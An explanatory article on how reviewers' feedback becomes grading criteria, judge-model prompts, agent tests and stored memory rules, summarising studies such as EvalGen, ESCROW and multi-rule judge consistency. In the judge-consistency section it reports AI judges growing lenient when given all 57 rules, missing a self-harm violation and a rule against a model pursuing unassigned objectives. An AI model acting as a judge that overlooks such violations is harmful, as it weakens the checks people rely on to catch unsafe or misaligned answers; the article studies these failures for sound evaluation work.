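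Suppose an evaluator at the shop grades ten replies for length, starting with a limit of 60 words. The sixth reply takes 85 words to explain how to return a coat with a broken zip. She decides customers need that much detail, so she raises the limit to 100.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 40 | 70 | 55 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 50 | 120 | 75 | 95 |
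| Grade | good | bad | good | bad | bad | good | good | bad | good | good |

She applied her current limit correctly every time, yet no single limit fits all ten grades, because she failed a reply of 70 words and passed one of 75. EvalGen's measure would rank four possible limits like this:

| Limit in the check | Bad replies caught | Good replies failed | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.67 |
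| 75 words | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.71 |
| 85 words | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.63 |
| 100 words | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.40 |

The best-fitting check has a limit of 75 words, which she never used, and the limit she now wants fits worst. In the user study, EvalGen allowed a false failure rate of at most 20%, and under that rule it would choose a limit of 85 words. If the shop used the 75-word check, it would reject every reply of 76 to 100 words, including clear instructions for returning a coat.

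If her grades had scattered randomly around one limit, collecting more of them would have brought the check closer to that limit. Ten more grades split the same way between her old and new limits would produce the same compromise. Another 90 grades under the new limit would outweigh the first five, but people use tools like EvalGen to avoid grading that many outputs.

She could look for drift by regrading the early replies without seeing her old grades. Random inconsistency should change grades in both directions, but here three grades would change, all from bad to good. Three random changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time, while six would do so only 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶).

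The new standard isn't necessarily better. Our evaluator had a good reason to allow longer replies, but the participants who stopped requiring every entity to be a proper noun may have either realised that the rule was too strict or got used to a fault that GPT-3.5-Turbo kept repeating. In the second case, their checks would also miss the fault in the next model they tested.

### When the judge's prompt changes the standard

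A standard can also change when someone writes it into a judge model's prompt. In *Engineering a human-aligned LLM evaluation workflow with Prodigy and DSPy*, a tutorial from the annotation software maker Explosion, a developer reviewed 30 summaries of clinical cases. To turn the reviews into scores, the developer weighted completeness at 0.5, accuracy at 0.3 and conciseness at 0.2, but the weights for completeness and accuracy were swapped in the judge's prompt.

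The human formula gives 0.7 to a concise summary that is complete but contains a major error, and 0.5 to a concise one that is accurate but incomplete. The judge's formula reverses these scores. Across 30 summaries, too few for a precise estimate, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the human ones, and the swapped weights may be part of the reason. The developer then tuned the summarising program to raise the judge's score, which rose from 53.9 to 68.1 on 100 other cases. The improvement might be smaller under the human weights.

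### One rule or fifty-seven

A judge model may apply a criterion differently depending on what else is in its prompt, even when the criterion's wording stays the same. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemma-4-31B. The judges decided whether chatbot answers in 500 scenarios broke any of 57 rules, which were a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec. They saw the rules either one at a time or all together.

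In one scenario, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot said that it generally was, gave doses and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules. In another example from Liao and colleagues, a user asked whether their family would be better off if they died, and the chatbot answered yes. Olmo-3-32B found that this broke the rule against encouraging self-harm when given that rule alone, but not when given the full set.

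Depending on the judge, verdicts differed significantly between the two settings for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, and the judges were almost always more lenient with the full set. All six were less likely to find a violation of the rule that forbids a model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given.

An answer that breaks any rule in a set fails the whole set, so a judge's overall verdict should match the most severe of the verdicts on individual rules. Liao and colleagues found that the rate of conflict between the two rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with 57. When judges had to list a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the two almost always agreed, so the conflict came from how they read the individual rules, not from how they combined the verdicts.

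Some of the increase would occur even without leniency. If a judge wrongly flagged a rule in 1% of separate checks, 57 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm for 44% of faultless answers (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). The study shows that the verdicts conflict, but it has no correct verdicts to compare them with. "Be concise and conversational" was one of the rules with the largest shifts, and a judge given only that rule may fault an answer that other rules require to be thorough.

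*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for separate verdicts. Against reference labels, judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time than when they assessed a whole checklist at once. The criteria came from tests of following instructions, and they probably conflict less than broad principles do. Separate checks are also far from perfect. GPT-4o, an older model that many such tests still used as a judge, reached 84.4% on the easier criteria but only 56.0% on the harder ones, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o3 reached 84.8% on the harder ones, but it had also helped to set the reference labels.

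The shifts are too regular to be random noise. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), judges agreed with themselves at least 98% of the time when they repeated the same evaluation. On medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it evaluated them separately or jointly. Because each conversation had several criteria, only 36% of conversations kept all their verdicts. Even reordering the criteria could change a verdict.

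Liao and colleagues tried three ways to make the judges more consistent:

- **Prompting.** Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced the conflict for three judges but increased it for Muse Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5.
- **Training.** They rewarded Gemma for overall verdicts that matched its own separate ones. On scenarios held back from training, the rate of conflict fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. This took 665 GPU-hours, and it would also teach Gemma any false alarms in the separate verdicts.
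- **Rewriting the rules.** One AI agent revised the rules while another searched for ambiguous cases. The two best versions added explicit priorities and exemptions. They removed the conflict in 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios and introduced it in 4.0%. People would still have to check that the new rules meant what the original authors intended.

Explicit priorities alone do not reliably make evaluators more consistent. When Liao and colleagues restored the Model Spec's ranking of its rules, three judges became more consistent and two became less so.

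### Criteria written by experts

Some developers ask experts to settle the criteria in advance. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria for judging the answers. Each criterion had to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information needed to apply it. Independent experts then reviewed the criteria, with 93.9% agreement on whether they were valid.

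Agreement was much lower when two experts applied the criteria to answers. On 101 tasks, κ between them was 0.589, about the same as between GPT-4.1 and the experts (0.605). For example, two lawyers can agree that an answer should explain the main risk but disagree about whether one vague sentence does so.

Physicians had similar difficulty with HealthBench, a test of medical answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 29,511 cases in which physicians, usually two, decided whether an answer met a criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of verdicts were "met", two people answering at random in that proportion would disagree in 35.4% of cases, which puts κ at roughly 0.36. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, over whether an answer had sought enough context. These figures compare different experts, so they can't show whether any one expert's standard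 changed.

Narrower criteria seem to improve agreement between evaluators. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad principles for judging health advice with a tree of yes-or-no items. The automated evaluator's agreement with a panel of six experts rose from κ = 0.431 to 0.787.

Such criteria take a lot of work. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used 14 clinicians: two defined the tasks, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. *ClinConsensus* (2026) used a pilot batch before fixing the number of criteria at 30 per case. Shorter lists had missed important content, and longer ones had drawn attention to minor details. A pilot lets experts make some of their changes to the criteria before the grades count. One EvalGen participant similarly said that everyone should have to look at 20 outputs first.

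Developers also train models on expert criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how weighted criteria can form a reward for reinforcement learning. In a simple version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. If the shop gives a weight of 5 to the right refund period, 2 to a friendly tone and 1 to brevity, a brief, friendly reply with the wrong period gets 3/8, or 0.375. If the judge overlooks the error because it is reading the whole list, the reply gets 1, the same as a perfect one.

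*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that this kind of training substantially improves how well models follow complex instructions and perform simulated office tasks. Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 training prompts, which would take about 170 to 670 hours at one minute per criterion. Liao and colleagues did not train models on the verdicts they compared, so it is still unclear how much inconsistent judging reduces such gains.

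### Regrading, dating and adding examples

The most direct way to deal with drift is to regrade earlier outputs after the criteria change. If our evaluator regraded her first five replies under the 100-word limit, all ten grades would reflect that limit. The extra work grows quickly if she keeps changing her mind. With 100 replies and a change after every 20, regrading all earlier replies each time would add 20 + 40 + 60 + 80 = 200 grades to the original 100.

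She can save work by regrading only the replies the change affects, here the three early ones of 61 to 100 words. To find them, she needs a separate grade for each criterion, because a thumbs-down on the whole reply might have been for its tone. Four EvalGen participants wanted to grade this way, but with seven criteria, 100 replies would need 700 grades instead of 100.

Software can regrade more easily, but someone must check that the new wording had the intended effect. *RubricArmor* (2026) has a model grade the same answer under the old and new criteria. A reviewing model then rejects the change if it excludes valid answers, and doesn't treat a different verdict as enough to show that the change worked. A verdict may also stay the same when it should change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of medical criteria, which should have reversed the verdicts, but they reversed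 for only 16.8% of answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those from LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may have been poor opposites because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, although the researchers checked the pairs by hand.

Recording a dated version of the criteria with every grade, as Project Lily's changing guidelines would require, takes almost no effort. Judge models' prompts need version numbers too. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates an unannounced change by giving the same judge model a stricter prompt, which tells it to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. Without a version number, a developer might think the lower scores meant that the system had got worse.

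But dates don't make old grades usable. Our evaluator has given only five grades under her new limit, and only one of them is bad. Any limit from 95 to 119 words would fit all five. To narrow that range, she must regrade old replies or grade new ones.

Examples can clarify a criterion whose wording is unclear. The shop could attach the 85-word reply about the coat to its length rule and note that it passes because the customer needs every step. Shankar and colleagues suggest putting good and bad outputs in the judge's prompt. Chopra and colleagues' scoring tool, Attune, instead keeps user-scored records as a test set and shows how closely the automatic scores match the user's.

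The shop would need different examples for each purpose, since a judge's verdict on a reply is weak evidence of its accuracy if the prompt already contained the right verdict. Examples also lengthen the prompt. Two 80-word replies for each of 57 rules would add 9,120 words to a prompt that contained them all. Checking each rule separately would keep its examples next to it but require 57 requests per answer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which had a list of more typical length, used 41,180 requests to GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written answers to medical questions, or about 12 per answer.

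Examples also go out of date. If the shop had attached the fourth reply to its original rule as an example of a reply that was too long, the judge might keep rejecting 90-word replies after the limit rose to 100.

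## Review notes turned into test cases and stored rules

A review note usually concerns one answer an agent has already given. To improve later answers, a company has to turn the note into something lasting, such as a test the agent must pass or a rule it must follow. In *ESCROW*, Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does both. They work at the bank BMO, where an agent called FinDAS audits the payslips, tax forms and financial statements that people submit with mortgage applications.

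The agent's model has fixed weights, and the agent's behaviour depends mainly on more than 100 "skills", written procedures that a language model derived from 78 policy documents. ESCROW improves the agent by rewriting these skills. Reviewers typically mark one case as wrong and give the right result, so the system has to work out the general rule itself.

### From a comment to a test

A language model called the converter turns each usable comment into a structured case. The case contains a description of the failure and a task for the agent to run, with pass criteria and an expected output. The converter also chooses a category:

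- "hallucination" for a made-up or unsupported value
- "special" for a situation that the policies don't cover, or a goal the agent gave up on
- "general" for a small error in a largely correct answer

The converter may not add requirements that the comment doesn't state. It leaves the expected output empty if the comment doesn't supply the exact value. In an invented example, two comments on the shop's answer might go through the fields like this:

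| Field | "EU customers have 14 days, not 7." | "Not great." |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the failure | The agent gave an EU customer 7 days instead of 14 | The evaluator disliked the answer |
| Category | Hallucination, if no policy supports 7 days | Unclear |
| Task | A customer in Lyon asks how long she has to return a coat | The same |
| Pass criteria | The answer gives 14 days | None that the comment supports |
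| Expected output | 14 days | Empty |
| Result | A test | Skipped, with a reason |

The evaluator's original note, "The refund period is wrong for EU customers", falls between the two. It doesn't give the right period, so the expected output would stay empty. The only criterion it supports is that the answer must not say 7 days, so an answer of 30 days would pass. The converter might also skip the note, because it is instructed to skip a comment if it can't reconstruct the correct result.

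Even the precise comment leaves the category uncertain. "General" would also fit, since the rest of the answer was fine. The choice matters because ESCROW responds to hallucinations by making the agent trace each value to a source. Tracing would not help if the shop's policy document were out of date.

The converter produces at most one test case per note. If an evaluator reports a wrong refund period and a broken link in the same note, the converter must combine them in one test case or drop one. An agent that corrected only the refund period would still fail the combined test.

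The converter lists the comments it skips, with a reason for each. Shu and colleagues don't report how many it skips. A company could send the list to its reviewers, preferably soon, since Airbnb staff reported missing knowledge more accurately during a conversation than afterwards.

When a company first installs ESCROW, it may have a backlog of general advice, such as "be careful with handwritten forms", that can't become a test. Such advice made up about 3% of the feedback at BMO. A classifier attaches each piece of advice to the most relevant skill, and the agent reads the advice whenever it uses that skill. The advice keeps the reviewer's meaning, but ESCROW never tests it, and contradictory advice can build up. The classifier runs only once, so the converter skips any later comment that can't become a test.

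### From tests to a new procedure

One of the real comments said the agent had calculated the base pay on a payslip as the hourly rate times the hours worked, when it should have read the printed figure. This mistake can hide a forgery. A forged payslip might show 80 hours at $30, which comes to $2,400, but print a base pay of $3,000. An agent that records $2,400 as the printed figure will compare its calculation with itself and find nothing wrong.

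Under the revised skill, the agent must read the printed line and use the calculation only as a check. The skill also includes instructions for payslips that give no hourly rate, a case the reviewer's comment had covered.

To make such revisions, ESCROW divides the cases into batches, and a separate copy of a language model diagnoses each batch and proposes changes to the skills. ESCROW drops the changes to a skill unless at least 40% of the copies proposed changing it. Another model, instructed to leave out one-off suggestions, then merges the remaining proposals, and a third rewrites the skill.

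The vote partly protects against a single mistaken comment, but it can also discard a correct comment about a rare fault. With ten batches, a fault that appears in one case reaches only one copy of the model. For the vote to pass, at least three other copies must propose changes to the same skill based on their own batches, and the merging step may still remove the suggestion as a one-off.

The agent then attempts the current cases with the revised skills, without seeing the descriptions of the failures. It also attempts a sample of cases that earlier versions solved. In every category, the revision must satisfy

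new pass rate ≥ 0.95 × pass rate at the start of the run.

If the agent started at 80% on hallucination cases, a revision that scores below 76% on them fails, however much it improves the other categories. ESCROW compares the remaining revisions on accuracy and cost, and keeps up to three. Each change is a readable edit to a written procedure, so a compliance officer can check it before approving it.

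### What the BMO tests showed

Shu and colleagues tested the result on 210 new cases, 70 from each category. A case counted as passed if the agent got it right in at least one of three attempts.

| How the agent got its instructions | All cases | Hallucination | Special |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies only | 21.0% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Skills written by a model from the policies | 23.3% | 4.3% | 0% |
| The same skills, edited by experts | 60.0% | 65.7% | 42.9% |
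| One update using all the feedback | 65.7% | 71.4% | 51.4% |
| AutoSkill, an earlier method | 71.0% | 80.0% | 54.3% |
| ESCROW | 80.0% | 91.4% | 62.9% |

ESCROW and AutoSkill had different results on 37 cases, and ESCROW won 28 of them. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only 0.26% of the time. But allowing three attempts makes every method look more useful than it is, because an auditor that has to check its own work three times to find one right answer is not very useful. ESCROW led by 9.0 percentage points with three attempts and 14.4 with one, although success rates on one attempt can't be higher than those in the table.

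The experiment doesn't show how much converting comments into structured cases helped, because the rival methods that learned from feedback received the same converted cases and no version received the raw comments. The researchers also didn't vary how precise or accurate the comments were.

They did vary other parts of the system. When they used 40 cases instead of 210 to improve the skills, the standard version passed 76.2% of the test cases, only 3.8 points less.

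| Change to ESCROW | Test cases passed |
|---|---|
| None | 76.2% |
| No vote on proposed changes | 73.3% |
| Stricter agreement between proposals | 71.9% |
| Only one revision kept at a time | 71.4% |
| No loss allowed in any category | 74.8% |
| Any loss allowed in a category | 74.3% |
| Batches of 1 case | 72.4% |
| Batches of 4 cases | 59.5% |
| Batches of 20 cases | 55.2% |
| All 40 cases in one batch | 72.4% |

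Most of these differences are too small to interpret with confidence. Removing the vote lowered the score by 2.9 points, or six cases, while the standard version's score has a margin of error of about 6 points. The drop with batches of 4 and 20 is much larger, and the researchers attribute it to sensitivity to batch size. But the smallest and largest batches both did far better, which is odd. Each setting was run only once, so chance differences in the rewriting could explain part of the pattern.

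The evidence for keeping old cases as tests is stronger. In another experiment, ESCROW revised the skills four times, each time with 210 new cases. After the first round, the agent passed about 85% of the cases it had learned from, whether or not ESCROW reused cases from earlier rounds. After the fourth round, it passed 83.8% of all 840 cases with reuse and 70.0% without it. The difference is about 116 cases, so without reuse, later revisions had undone many earlier corrections. On new cases, the advantage of reuse was 3.3 points, which could be chance.

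On τ-bench, a public test where agents serve simulated customers, ESCROW tied for first on retail tasks and led by one case out of 25 on airline tasks.

The researchers acknowledge that ESCROW improves less when feedback is sparse or noisy. They argue that the vote and the minimum pass rates limit the damage from unreliable comments, though they also slow improvement. But the pass rates measure agreement with tests that come from those same comments. If an evaluator at the shop confidently wrote that EU customers have 30 days, an agent that correctly said 14 would fail the resulting test.

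Keeping old cases could make such an error harder to remove. Once the agent learned to say 30 days, the case would join the solved cases and count against any later version that gave the right period. A policy change would make once-correct tests penalize right answers too, just as a change of criteria makes old grades unreliable. The shop would therefore need to know which comment or policy each test came from so that it could delete the outdated ones.

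### Comments that redirect a workflow

*One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses comments to redirect work still in progress. A user describes in a sentence or two what to test in a language model, and the system chooses suitable benchmarks, prepares the data, selects scoring methods and writes a report. It pauses at certain points so that the user can approve the plan, edit it or type an objection.

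A language model reads the objection, along with a record of the steps so far and any automatic warning that caused the pause. It converts them into four fields:

- whether to continue or go back
- which earlier step to return to, if any
- changes to stored information, such as the user's request or the list of benchmarks
- whether to stop pausing for the same kind of warning

The user's comment can still change the test after the model has decided whether to continue. If the user writes, "Fine, but I mainly care about medicine", the model can continue and add "medicine" to the stored request. It could instead return to the benchmark search, because the current plan may have no medical questions. If it continued without updating anything, the comment might have no effect.

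In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a test of broad general knowledge and "some light reasoning". One-Eval's plan includes MATH-500, a set of competition-level maths problems. Suppose the user objects, "The maths looks too hard." The model could send the workflow back to the benchmark search and record a preference for easier problems. But the search step has instructions to keep earlier recommendations unless the user explicitly asks to remove them, so MATH-500 might stay in the plan beside an easier test. A note that said "Remove MATH-500" would be less likely to go wrong.

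Approval can be ambiguous too. A user who answers a warning with "That's fine" may mean only that it is fine this time. If the model sets the fourth field to true, a remark about one plan becomes a standing rule, and One-Eval will stop pausing for that kind of warning.

Shen and colleagues ran One-Eval on 100 requests without human corrections, and it produced a complete plan for 84. They could have tested the feedback component on the other 16 by having a person explain what was wrong with each plan. The results show how well One-Eval works without feedback, but not whether it interprets comments correctly.

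### A verdict or the right answer

An agent can also write its own rules after each task. In *Learning on the Job*, an agent with fixed weights attempted 97 banking tasks four times each. Each task had a simulated customer, and the agent could search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, it received feedback and saved what it had learned as notes in a memory system called Spark, which it could search during later tasks.

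The researchers compared two grades of feedback. One was a bare verdict on whether the task had succeeded. The other added the correct sequence of actions after a failure. This determined what the agent could store:

| Result of the task | With a verdict only | With the correct answer after failures |
|---|---|---|
| Success | "WHEN this situation occurs, THEN take this action" | The same |
| Failure | "WHEN this situation occurs, do NOT take this action" | "WHEN this situation occurs, THEN take the correct action" |

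When feedback on a failure gave only a verdict, the agent was not allowed to guess the right action. When the agent had the correct answer, software checked that the new rule included every decisive detail, such as the product name or the amount. If any were missing, the software blocked the rule from being saved and listed them. This check was useful because summaries often keep the general lesson but drop the specific value the agent needs.

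| Model | Feedback stored | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts and correct answers | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdicts and correct answers | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

Correct answers helped most with tasks the agent couldn't solve by itself. Without stored feedback, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 5 of these when it learned from verdicts and 22 when it also received correct answers. A verdict of failure rules out only one course of action, so without the correct answer the agent still has to find one that works.

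After a success, Mistral Large succeeded on its next attempt at the same task 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% of the time with correct answers. This doesn't necessarily mean the rules based on verdicts were better, because correct answers led to success on harder tasks, where success may be harder to repeat.

The correct answers in this study were also more complete than most review notes, including the evaluator's original one about refunds. The repeated attempts show that the agent can learn to handle situations it has met before, but they don't test new kinds of tasks. The researchers ran each version once, and Mistral Large was the only model they tested with verdicts alone. They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark.

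The feedback was perfectly reliable because a program compared the bank's database at the end of each task with the correct result. The researchers acknowledge that real feedback may be late, missing or wrong, but they exclude such noise from the study. They say other parts of Spark deal with it by ranking trusted notes higher and automatically removing or reconciling bad ones. The experiment doesn't test whether these functions work with wrong feedback.

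Some of the agent's instructions keep it from diluting a correct rule with its own guesses, but they would also protect a rule based on a mistaken correction. The agent titles a rule based on a success or a correct answer "VERIFIED RULE". It must then follow the rule or explain why it doesn't apply, and may not weaken or contradict the rule. It can record a conflict in a separate note or combine two rules for similar situations.

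A partial safeguard applies when the agent follows a stored rule and fails. The agent must rate the rule as incorrect if the new feedback shows that the rule supported the wrong action, and the rule may then rank lower in later searches. This works only if the new feedback is right.

### Asking first and correcting afterwards

An agent that serves one person often has to ask for the right answer, whereas a banking agent can look for it in policy documents. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, the agent asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous and its memory contains nothing relevant. If a user asks for her favourite drink and the agent has no note about drinks, it asks which one she prefers and stores her answer before acting. It can ask at most one question per task.

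Kate can also correct the agent after it acts. Unless the judge model filters out her correction as uninformative, the software compares the resulting note with the most similar one in memory. If the two are similar enough, a model merges them and the merged note replaces the old one. Otherwise, the software adds the new note.

In the paper's example, Kate says she likes Coke. The next day she is sleepy and asks for a drink, and the agent brings Coke again. She tells it she prefers tea when she is sleepy. The agent did not ask first because it already had an answer in memory, though one that was too general. A stored rule can therefore keep an agent from asking the question that would show where the rule doesn't apply.

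The paper proves that corrections are necessary if preferences can change without a visible sign. If a user prefers one of two options and switches to the other at a random moment, an agent that never learns from corrections will make at least 25 mistakes on average over 100 tasks. An agent that updates its memory after the first correction makes only one mistake per change. The proof assumes that every correction is true and reveals the right choice.

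The researchers tested the agent with simulated users, 40 for household robot tasks and 20 for online shopping. The agent learned the users' preferences, then learned again after the researchers changed them. The table gives success rates on new tasks after each round of learning, when the agent had to rely on memory alone.

| Agent | Robot, original preferences | Robot, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
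|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After preferences changed in the robot tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than the one without memory. Its notes were out of date, but it rarely asked questions because it had them. Corrections fixed this. In the shopping tasks, the agent that could only ask did much better than the one without memory even after the change, so outdated notes are not always worse than none.

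Adding questions to corrections raised the success rates by only 0.5 to 3.4 points. Questions helped more at the start, when they let the agent avoid mistakes it would otherwise have learned from one at a time.

The researchers acknowledge that their system doesn't explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback, and suggest that future systems could detect conflicts and ask the user about them. Without such a step, a careless correction could overwrite a useful note. For example, if Kate said "I don't like tea" when she meant one brand of green tea, the merged note might lose her preference for tea when she is sleepy.

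### How one wrong rule spreads

A wrong rule in memory can affect every task in which the agent retrieves it, and there may be no other rule on the subject to outweigh it. This differs from training a reward model, where one wrong label among thousands has little effect because the other labels outweigh it.

A correct comment can cause this problem if software drops one condition. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 questions about refunds a month, 300 of them from EU customers, and the refund period is 14 days for EU customers and 7 days for everyone else. The agent tells everyone 7 days, so it gives 300 wrong answers a month. The evaluator reports that EU customers have 14 days, but the agent stores only "The refund period is 14 days."

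If the agent uses this rule for a share u of the questions from each group, the number of wrong answers is

300 × (1 − u) + 700 × u = 300 + 400u.

When the agent always uses the rule, it gives 700 wrong answers, more than twice as many as before the correction. When it uses the rule half the time, it gives 500. An agent can also fail to use a good rule it has retrieved, which is a separate problem.

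The shop may take a long time to notice the mistake. If 2% of customers who get a wrong answer complain, it can expect about 50 wrong answers for each complaint. A customer outside the EU who hears that she has 14 days has no reason to complain until the shop refuses her refund. If the shop treated her silence as success, an agent that rates its notes by results, like the one in *Learning on the Job*, would mark the rule as correct and might rank it higher.

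Sharing memory between agents increases both the benefit of good rules and the harm from bad ones. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% without notes to 28.9% when it could read notes written by Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, from 24.8% to 31.4%, when it read Mistral Large's notes. A wrong refund rule in a shared memory would reach other agents just as easily, whereas a separate memory for each user would limit it to one user.

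Tests like ESCROW's can stop an overgeneral rule before it affects customers, if some of the tests involve customers outside the EU. Even then, a revision can meet the minimum pass rate while breaking some correct answers. If the agent passed 60 of 70 cases in a category, a revision needs to pass only 57, so it could break three correct answers about refunds.

Shu and colleagues calculate that if a revision breaks 10% of the cases that depend on a skill, ESCROW's sample of 20 old cases has an 88% chance of including at least one broken case (1 − 0.9²⁰). But ESCROW doesn't reject a revision just because one case fails, so the chance of stopping it can be much lower. A person who reads the newly failed cases could notice a problem that isn't visible in the pass rate.

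Keeping the evaluator's original note beside the rule that came from it would also help. ESCROW links each skill to the relevant policy clause and records every edit, which makes a faulty change easier to trace. If someone at the shop saw a customer in New York receive the 14-day answer, she could compare the stored rule with the note and put back "for EU customers".

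## Experiments that corrupt or enrich an agent's feedback

An evaluator's note can be accurate and lose nothing in conversion, yet still fail to help because the agent ignores it or drops a correct answer in response. To study how agents react, researchers have deliberately changed the feedback and measured the effects. Programs or language models supplied the feedback in the three main experiments below, so the results show how agents use feedback but not how people give it.

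### Flipped verdicts

Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, improved a booking agent by rewriting its standing instructions. The agent, built on GPT-4o mini, helps simulated users find hotels, restaurants, attractions and trains. Its weights never change. Each round of improvement has five steps:

1. The agent holds 10 conversations with simulated users.
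2. A language model reads each conversation turn by turn. After every turn it predicts the user's mood and whether the conversation will succeed, gives its reasons and suggests an improvement.
3. A program checks whether the agent met the user's goal.
4. The commenting model summarises its comments and the program's verdict for each conversation, then merges the ten summaries.
5. Another model reads the instructions and the feedback, including those from earlier rounds, and writes two new versions of the instructions. The version that does better in new conversations goes into the next round.

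In one conversation, the user wanted a train on Tuesday but the agent searched for Sunday. The comment on that turn pointed out the wrong day, and the summary advised updating the search whenever the user gives a day or time.

The researchers then reversed 20%, 40% or 60% of the program's verdicts, so that some failures counted as successes and vice versa. The agent did about as well with 20% or 40% reversed as it did with correct verdicts, but worse with 60% reversed. The paper shows these results as curves, without exact figures in the text. With correct verdicts, the method raised the success rate from 42.0% to an average of 61.9%.

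A verdict that is wrong 40% of the time is almost worthless. If successes and failures are equally common, a reliable verdict carries 1 bit, and this one carries

1 + 0.4 × log₂(0.4) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6) = 0.03 bits.

Since the agent still improved about as much, most of the useful information must have come from elsewhere, probably from the comments on individual turns, which the commenting model writes before it receives the verdict. If the program had wrongly marked the train conversation as a success, the model would still have written its accurate comment about the wrong day. The model could spot such errors because it was given the user's goal and the agent's database searches as well as the conversation. Withholding either the goal or the searches made the results worse.

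A verdict that is wrong 60% of the time carries as much information as one that is wrong 40% of the time, but it favors the wrong answer. Flipping 60% of verdicts may also have affected the choice between the two new versions of the instructions. Suppose one version succeeds in 60% of conversations and the other in 50%. With 40% of verdicts flipped, they would appear to succeed 52% and 50% of the time, so the better version would still tend to be chosen. With 60% flipped, they would appear to succeed 48% and 50% of the time, and the worse version would tend to be chosen.

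Flipping just 25% of labels did more damage in Páez Franco's control tasks, where the reward models learned only from the labels.

Lin and colleagues did not test flipped verdicts without the turn-by-turn comments, so their explanation for the agent's resilience is plausible but unproven. When all the verdicts were correct, commenting on every turn made little difference:

| Feedback used to rewrite the instructions | Success rate |
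|---|---|
| None (original instructions) | 42.0% |
| Numerical scores, in an earlier method | 55.4% |
| Comments on whole conversations | 56.5% |
| Comments on each turn | 57.5% |
| Comments on each turn, plus earlier instructions and feedback | 61.9% |

The experiment also corrupted only the verdicts, and only at random. A commenting model that wrongly applied a 7-day limit on coat returns to every customer would repeat the mistake in every conversation, and its turn-by-turn comments would spread the error.

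### Warnings in the middle of a task

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied feedback that interrupts an agent during a task, whereas the booking agent received its feedback between conversations. They trained a small model, called a critic, to predict at each step whether the task would fail. The critic distinguished failing cases from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.94.

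When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, software either undid the agent's last step or added a warning that the step "may lead to task failure". The researchers then replaced this generic warning with what they describe as a short explanation based on the task, the steps so far and the last step. The table shows success rates on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents.

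| What the agent received | Qwen-3-8B | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 57.0% | 64.0% |
| Generic warning | 49.7% | 36.7% |
| Explanation | 54.0% | 24.7% |

The explanation was slightly better than the generic warning for Qwen-3-8B and much worse for MiniMax-M2.1. Qwen's 4.3-point improvement is smaller than the 5 points the experiment could reliably detect. Both agents did best with no warning.

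The explanations were probably not specific. The agent's own model wrote them, so they could not add facts that the model lacked. The template in the paper's appendix gives only the predicted probability of failure and tells the agent to stop, think more carefully and try a different approach. If the agents received that text, the experiment compared a mild warning with a forceful one. It therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a note that names the fault, such as "The refund period is wrong for EU customers".

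### Tasks recovered and tasks disrupted

To explain why an accurate critic can do harm, Vasudev and colleagues run each task with and without interruptions. They call a task recovered if the agent fails alone but succeeds with interruptions, and disrupted if the reverse happens. In one run of 100 questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly by itself. The interruptions recovered 7 tasks and disrupted 11:

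| | Fails with interruptions | Succeeds with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | 35 | 7 |
| Succeeds alone | 11 | 47 |

The agent therefore lost four correct answers overall. In general, if p is the share of tasks the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that interruptions recover, and d the share of successes that they disrupt, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

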